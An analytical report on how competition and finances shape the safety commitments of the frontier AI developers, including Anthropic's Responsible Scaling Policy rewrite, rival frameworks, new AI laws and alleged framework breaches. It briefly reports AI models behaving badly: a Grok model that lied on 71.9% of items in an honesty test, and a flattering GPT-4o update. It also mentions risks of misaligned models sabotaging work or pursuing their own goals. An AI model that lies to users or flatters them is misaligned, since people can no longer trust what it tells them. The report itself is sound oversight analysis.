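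Anthropic has more cash. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Its third-quarter loss also makes its finances look worse than they are, because it included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its problem is the amount it has promised to spend, nearly all of it on computing.

According to Sacra's breakdown, $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. The rest averages about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, which is 1.7 times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases. To pay these bills without new outside money, Anthropic has to keep growing for years.

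These commitments make delay expensive, because a company pays for its computers whether or not its newest model is on sale. During a two-month delay for extra tests, the company can still sell its older models and put the machines to other work, so it loses less than two months' computing bill. But it may also lose customers, because many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to Sacra, move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Prices are under pressure too, and Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

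Google is under a different pressure, to defend its search business against rivals' chatbots. It doesn't need a new model to cover next year's expenses, because its parent, Alphabet, can pay for much of its AI work out of profits. Alphabet had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $85 billion by selling shares to the public in 2026.

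### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe its business and its risks in a filing called an S-1. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns in the filing that stronger safeguards can cost it money by limiting where it deploys a model or delaying the model's release.

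Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. It would lose some of that revenue by enforcing its rules fully. The figure probably overstates the revenue lost to safety, because commercial terms also cover matters that have little to do with safety, and a customer who breaks a rule may also make many legitimate purchases.

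Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also highlights its core business plan of using its models to build better models. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. This is unusually direct evidence for the first two steps in the argument against the industry, because the company states in a legal document that competition requires it to speed up AI research.

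The risk warnings are weaker evidence. Companies list every plausible danger in an S-1 because shareholders who lose money can sue over omitted risks. Anthropic's warnings about extinction and about safeguards that might reduce sales don't show that it took a particular precaution or ever gave up a sale.

The same legal exposure can lead companies to disclose safety information. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic told investors in the amended filing of November 2 that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A public listing can therefore make a company more open about risk while giving it more shareholders who want growth.

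### Why OpenAI stayed private

OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. In September, Sam Altman said that doing so would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He argued that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest, and said it had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to let safety work progress.

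OpenAI also had good financial reasons to delay its listing. In June The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a *New York Times* report that advisers were recommending a delay because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX's had done badly after its listing. OpenAI was also making heavy losses, and Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. The company was leaning towards a delay months before the incidents that dominated the safety debate in September, so those incidents cannot be the whole explanation.

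OpenAI's safety argument may predate September. When the company disclosed its draft filing earlier in the year, it said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Fortune. That statement doesn't mention safety, though, and would fit almost any plan that shareholders might dislike. Market conditions and Altman's stated concern about safety were both reasons to wait, so the delay doesn't show which counted for more. Turning down a listing at an excellent price would have been much stronger evidence that safety mattered.

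### Who can overrule the shareholders

Alphabet is an ordinary listed company. Its shareholders elect the directors, although its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through special shares. The directors can spend heavily on safety if they think it serves the company in the long run, but this structure doesn't require them to put safety ahead of profit.

OpenAI and Anthropic are *public benefit corporations*, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The requirement to weigh that purpose is better at protecting directors who choose caution than at restraining those who don't. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a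 large enough stake can sue to enforce the requirement, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot use it to sue.

Both companies have therefore added a second layer of control. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board and can remove them. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

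OpenAI began as a nonprofit and spent months planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 it dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Fortune (2025) reported. Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, and it held about 26% of the shares at the time. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that, on safety and security questions, the directors would consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. As written, this rule is stronger than Anthropic's balancing duty, but it applies only when the directors classify a question as one of safety or security.

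OpenAI's history suggests that a board with full legal authority can still be unable to make a decision last when investors and staff oppose it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not cited a safety dispute, so the episode doesn't show investors defeating a safety decision.

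### Advertising, attention and business sales

The way a company charges affects what it wants from users. Advertising revenue grows with the number of advertisements people see, and so with the time they spend. A flat subscription has nearly the opposite effect in the short run, because someone who pays $20 a month and doubles their use costs the company more without paying more. The company still wants customers to feel attached enough to renew.

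ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, most of whom pay nothing, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in its free and cheaper versions. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimise for the time users spend on it. Advertising would give the company an incentive to do both even if it kept its word, and outsiders have few ways to check whether it does.

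Companies that offer companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner, are selling emotional attachment. They have trouble telling satisfied customers from dependent ones, since both come back every day. xAI added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025. Character.AI, a leading companion service, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators. It gave up a group of heavy users, which shows that legal and political risk can outweigh the value of users' attention.

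OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is one of the few documented cases in which users' approval affected a decision. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that it released the model because people who had tried it liked it. It withdrew the update within days. This is much better evidence than a revenue figure, because OpenAI described the warning, its decision and the reason. However, its account concerns users' approval rather than sales, and OpenAI did not mention pressure from a rival.

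Anthropic's income comes mostly from businesses and developers. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest. The company promised in a Super Bowl advertisement to keep Claude free of advertising. But charging by use gives developers a reason to tolerate inefficiency, because an AI agent that takes 50 steps on a job that needed 20 earns its developer more unless the customer notices the bill and changes supplier.

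### Evidence that safety pays

Anthropic depends on business customers, who can punish everyday failures. About 11,900 business customers supplied 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, and the five largest supplied about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. These customers can test a model before committing to it and can negotiate over security.

Anthropic's growth shows that a company can emphasise safety and still sell a great deal, though customers may have come for other reasons. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to its weaker position on practical model quality, after it released several unpopular models and OpenAI released an impressive one. Sacra reports that the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Customers clearly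 respond to performance and to threats to their own business. The evidence reviewed here includes no comparable case of large customers leaving a developer because its tests for biological weapons were poor. Such a case would be surprising, since that danger falls mainly on other people.

Insurance could in principle make up for this. An insurer that had to pay for the harm a model caused would charge a careless developer more, so the developer would pay every year for the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose better testing cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The expected annual loss falls by $100 million, so a well-informed insurer could lower the yearly premium by about that much, and the developer would save money if the testing cost less than the reduction.

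This works only if insurers can estimate the risk and pay the claims. Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that uses such a clause has no reason to reward careful developers, because it will not pay for their mistakes.

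Lawsuits have a similar limit. If a company worth $1.4 trillion caused a disaster that cost $7 trillion, it would go bankrupt, but its shareholders would lose only a fifth of that amount. Lawsuits therefore give companies the least incentive, relative to the damage, to prevent the largest disasters, even if the courts work perfectly.

The last argument is Amodei's claim that recruits spread good practice to the companies they turn down. This can be true only if scarce researchers care about safety and are willing to say so, and there is evidence that some do. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

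The mechanism also needs an employer whose practice is clearly better. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 had earlier worked at OpenAI, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. That month Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees' access. Amodei's account will have a clear example if candidates start citing this practice when they turn down other companies, and those companies then adopt it. There would need to be evidence that the candidates influenced the change, since a rival might also copy the practice because of a new law or a bad accident.

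### The Pentagon dispute

Several developers had restricted military use of their AI before governments became important customers. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies, making an exception to its ban on military use. After protests by its staff, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

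Google's explanation is evidence that competition influenced a restriction, though Google referred to competition among countries as well as among companies. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26.

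President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The measure also affected contractors' work for the department, which made it a larger threat than losing one contract.

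Rivals were ready to take Anthropic's place. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and policy to prevent both. Within days, after criticism from employees and users, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the original deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

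Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. A federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

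Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse argued on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

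In the dispute, Anthropic rejected the government's terms despite a strong financial reason to accept them. This is a rare case in which both a company's incentive and its decision are visible. The contract was worth at most about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The exclusion posed a greater financial risk, but revenue still rose from $4.7 billion that quarter to $11.6 billion in the next. No one knows what revenue would have been without the exclusion, and Anthropic still warns investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and sales.

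Some consumers rewarded the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend, though the publicity must have helped too. But competition made it easier for the government to punish the refusal, because a buyer loses little by punishing a strict supplier when a less restrictive one offers a similar product. OpenAI's motive for signing its agreement is less clear. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having seen a commercial opening, but the company could also have signed in good faith if it thought the law gave enough protection. The later amendment to the agreement is better evidence that criticism from staff and users can change a company's terms.

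### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies' political activity can also be compared with their public statements. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing powerful AI models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from frontier developers and made it easier to hold them liable for severe harm, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. A company can consistently support national rules and oppose state ones, but as long as Congress passes no such rules, that position leaves developers with fewer obligations.

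Anthropic also sought changes that softened SB 1047, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires, so the law demanded few changes from it and more from less careful rivals. Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting the law, though a company that wanted everyone to meet the same standard would also have supported it.

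Campaign money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

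Anthropic's donation matches its stated position and went to a cause that could bring the company more regulation. It was less than 0.1 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's calls for government oversight, but they are evidence of one executive's priorities and do not show that OpenAI's safety staff had less time or money for their work.

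## How the companies' safety commitments have changed

Comparing successive versions of a company's safety framework shows which promises the company was still willing to make as its models approached the framework's thresholds, but not whether its conduct changed when the promises did.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. So most of the industry once endorsed the pause commitment, at least on paper.

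### Anthropic's promise and its exception

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company originally grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before, and promised to pause training or release if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

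The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could also loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate. The change meant that ordinary competition could trigger the exception, and it came 16 months before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

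Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended such an exception when it first proposed these policies in 2023. METR wanted any company that used the exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the proposal and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other companies did not, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

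Anthropic gave technical reasons for most of its other changes before 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its voluntary disclosure of these small lapses gives outsiders some reason to trust its other reports.

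On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which has little to do with theft by employees. Karnofsky adds that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. The company therefore seems to have based the standard partly on what it could achieve by the release. It did not cite competitors, and it strengthened its actual protections that month despite narrowing the standard.

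### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026, and has revised the new version four times since. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training or release | Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing, but promises delay only in two cases that depend on rivals |
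| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic doesn't owe the strictest safeguards unless it is well ahead or its rivals have them too |
| Theft of models by foreign states | Anthropic must guard against it at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against it |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risk of misaligned models to acceptable levels | No threshold at this level |
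| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A public risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Plans | Safeguards outlined for the next two levels | A public roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding |

The new policy has separate lists for what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company's own list includes keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND that is meant to stop states from stealing a model. The old policy would eventually have required Anthropic to meet this standard even if other developers did not.

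Williams and Freund point out that before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind.

Appendix A contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern models that Anthropic classes as "highly capable", meaning they could dramatically speed up AI research.

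- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
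- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is what people who worry about a race to the bottom have in mind. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because it requires evidence about all the relevant competitors. If, for illustration, there were five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about 33% of the time.

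The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. By then it had already begun doing much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, although the timing looks as if the company moved the threshold just before it would have had to act on it. It had earlier promised to write reports on the danger of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on February 10.

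### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's official explanation, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is a *collective action problem*, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic argues that because total risk depends on every developer, pausing alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a dilemma it expected to face.

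Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason more bluntly in an interview with *Time* that Futurism quoted. He said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping training wouldn't help anyone. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

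Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the policy's design. If a model crossed a threshold, the company could be forced into a ruinous slowdown, so employees had a reason to conclude that no model had. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, an advocacy group. Karnofsky says he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

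He also thought Anthropic could not put the stricter safeguards in place in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar point in its announcement of the rewrite, citing RAND's judgement that the highest RAND security level is "currently not possible". The company could have defined the stricter levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it says it rejected this option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose.

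The policy describes the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Karnofsky disagrees, because he doubts that the other developers would stop under any realistic agreement. He still takes competition into account, allowing that a long slowdown might make sense if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same.

Williams and Freund, however, think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have led governments to address the collective action problem. Karnofsky answers that a company may spend a long time in a "grey zone", where it can neither show that the risk is low nor convince outsiders that it is high. Anthropic's experience assessing the risk from biological weapons gives him some support. It turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial,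 it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so a pause might have looked like a false alarm.

Anthropic cited competition as a cause of the rewrite in the policy, and Kaplan did so in his interview. The explanation is credible, and it fits the 2024 exception, which Anthropic wrote when it was a much smaller business. This is better evidence for the effect of competition than most dropped promises provide, but it doesn't show that competition was the only cause. A long pause would have been extremely expensive for Anthropic whatever its rivals did, and the thresholds were hard to measure.

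If Anthropic believes that no company can safely pause alone, it should want the law to bind all of them. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that it was doing less towards this than its own reasoning required. Hashim (2026) is more critical in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reporting that a draft federal bill Anthropic had been circulating was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Other evidence is more favourable. Anthropic broke with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In November Amodei called for federal legislation on testing, auditing and the speed of development.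 This record is too mixed to show how far Anthropic acts on its own argument.

### What Anthropic now does

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive about it. They found that Anthropic had become more open and had not lowered any existing protection, but had weakened its promises about future ones. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would now damage its reputation less.

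In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and that people must decide whether to trust Anthropic's leaders. The first claim is too strong, because the policy still contains firm promises about reports, whistleblowing and outside checks on procedure. But it is fairer about how durable those promises are, since Anthropic's board can change any of them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

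So far Anthropic has mostly kept its new commitments. It published risk reports in February and August 2026, just within the six-month limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives the company's reasons for thinking that harm from misaligned models is unlikely, describes the limits of that argument, and includes notes on unreleased models. By April the company had met two roadmap goals, one of which was only to launch some research projects. A harder goal was to build an internal method that finds *jailbreaks* (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early. Because Anthropic set these goals and judged its own success, meeting them is modest evidence of better protection.

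Some of this openness is not entirely voluntary. Williams and Freund note that the risk reports broadly match what companies must now tell authorities in California and the European Union. Anthropic goes further by publishing its reports.

The revisions since February have both tightened and loosened the policy. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, raising the level of skill a model needs to cross it but lowering the level of damage. The original wording covered AI that could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers AI that can replace the few world-leading specialists such a team would need, and damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough.

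In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Overall progress now has to accelerate, so a steady or slowing pace doesn't count even if it would have been much slower without AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that four months later the company decided, based on expected future models, that it had met the new threshold. Another July change requires completely unredacted risk reports to go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed this change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. It did not mention competitors in explaining any of these revisions.

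Anthropic's conduct has since diverged from its commitments again, this time by being more cautious than they require. In June 2026 it argued that a pause by a single developer would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company said on November 30 it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The two positions are compatible, because holding back a release is a smaller step than stopping training. But Anthropic did not write the pause into its policy, and two days later it still listed version 3.4 as current. It therefore remains free to end the pause whenever it likes.

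### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated a model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the rating was high or lower. In April 2025 the company rewrote the framework around two capability levels. A model with "high" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would handle it through other policies.

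The 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI justified this clause by pointing to competition, specifically through the marginal-risk argument, which is credible within limits. The third condition prevents OpenAI from matching the most careless company. But the protection it requires still depends on that company's standards, so if the rival's safeguards are very poor, OpenAI's could be poor too. The clause changed what OpenAI may do, and any use of it should leave a public record. After adopting it, OpenAI made its biological safeguards stricter. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT Agent as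 having high biological capability, as a precaution, and added protections.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework never contained as firm a promise to pause as Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models used internally for AI research, but its promises remained conditional on competitors.

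Meta's framework of February 2025 had stricter rules for stopping development but covered fewer risks, only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model at the "critical" level, and would not release one at the "high" level, until it had reduced the risk. But a model was critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could meet its own standard if a competitor had released a model that an attacker could use to do the same thing. Meta presented this as a measure of marginal risk, which matters for a company that was then publishing its models' weights.

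Between October 2024 and April 2025, all four companies published frameworks in which a rival's conduct could affect what they had to do. The dates are too close together, and the wording too different, to show that one company's change caused another's. Each company may have loosened its terms because another had, which would be a race to the bottom. Or they may have adopted a common design, since METR had recommended an exception of this kind in 2023, before any of them had a framework.

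Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The AI Safety Index found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped pause commitments, which is consistent with that fear but doesn't show that the rewrite was the cause.

### What the law now requires

Until 2025 a company could ignore its own framework without breaking any law written for the purpose. Three sets of rules have changed that.

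California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. A company can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

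*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. It reports that the approach has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois, and that California still has to decide basic matters such as how detailed a framework must be. The provisions for checking are the weaker part of the approach. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

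The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

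The European Union's rules go furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one accepted way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way. Under the code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic therefore still has a form of pause commitment in Europe, although it decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

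California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their yearly worldwide revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

A company can also limit its legal obligations by writing a separate document for the regulator. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the two documents cover different ground because it wants the voluntary policy to focus on the worst risks. Because the documents are separate, the company could drop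 its pause commitment in February without changing the one the law requires it to follow.

### Alleged breaches

Gallagher describes three cases in which a developer appeared to break its own framework.

xAI's is the clearest. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a rate of 49%.

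In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful aims. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Under that reading, OpenAI cannot yet reliably tell which models need the safeguards. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

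Google's case is partly a dispute about facts. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. On February 12, 2026, Google released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the new version ran on the older model and that the earlier evaluations still applied, then added that it had done more tests before the launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project took this as a sign that people had been using an unannounced model. If Google did run the extra tests, it had tested the model but not published a report.

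In Gallagher's account, each case ended with the company's own explanation, and she reports no penalty. xAI's release came before SB 53 took effect. The other two came after, but only California's attorney general can sue under the law, and no independent body settles such disputes before a model goes on sale.

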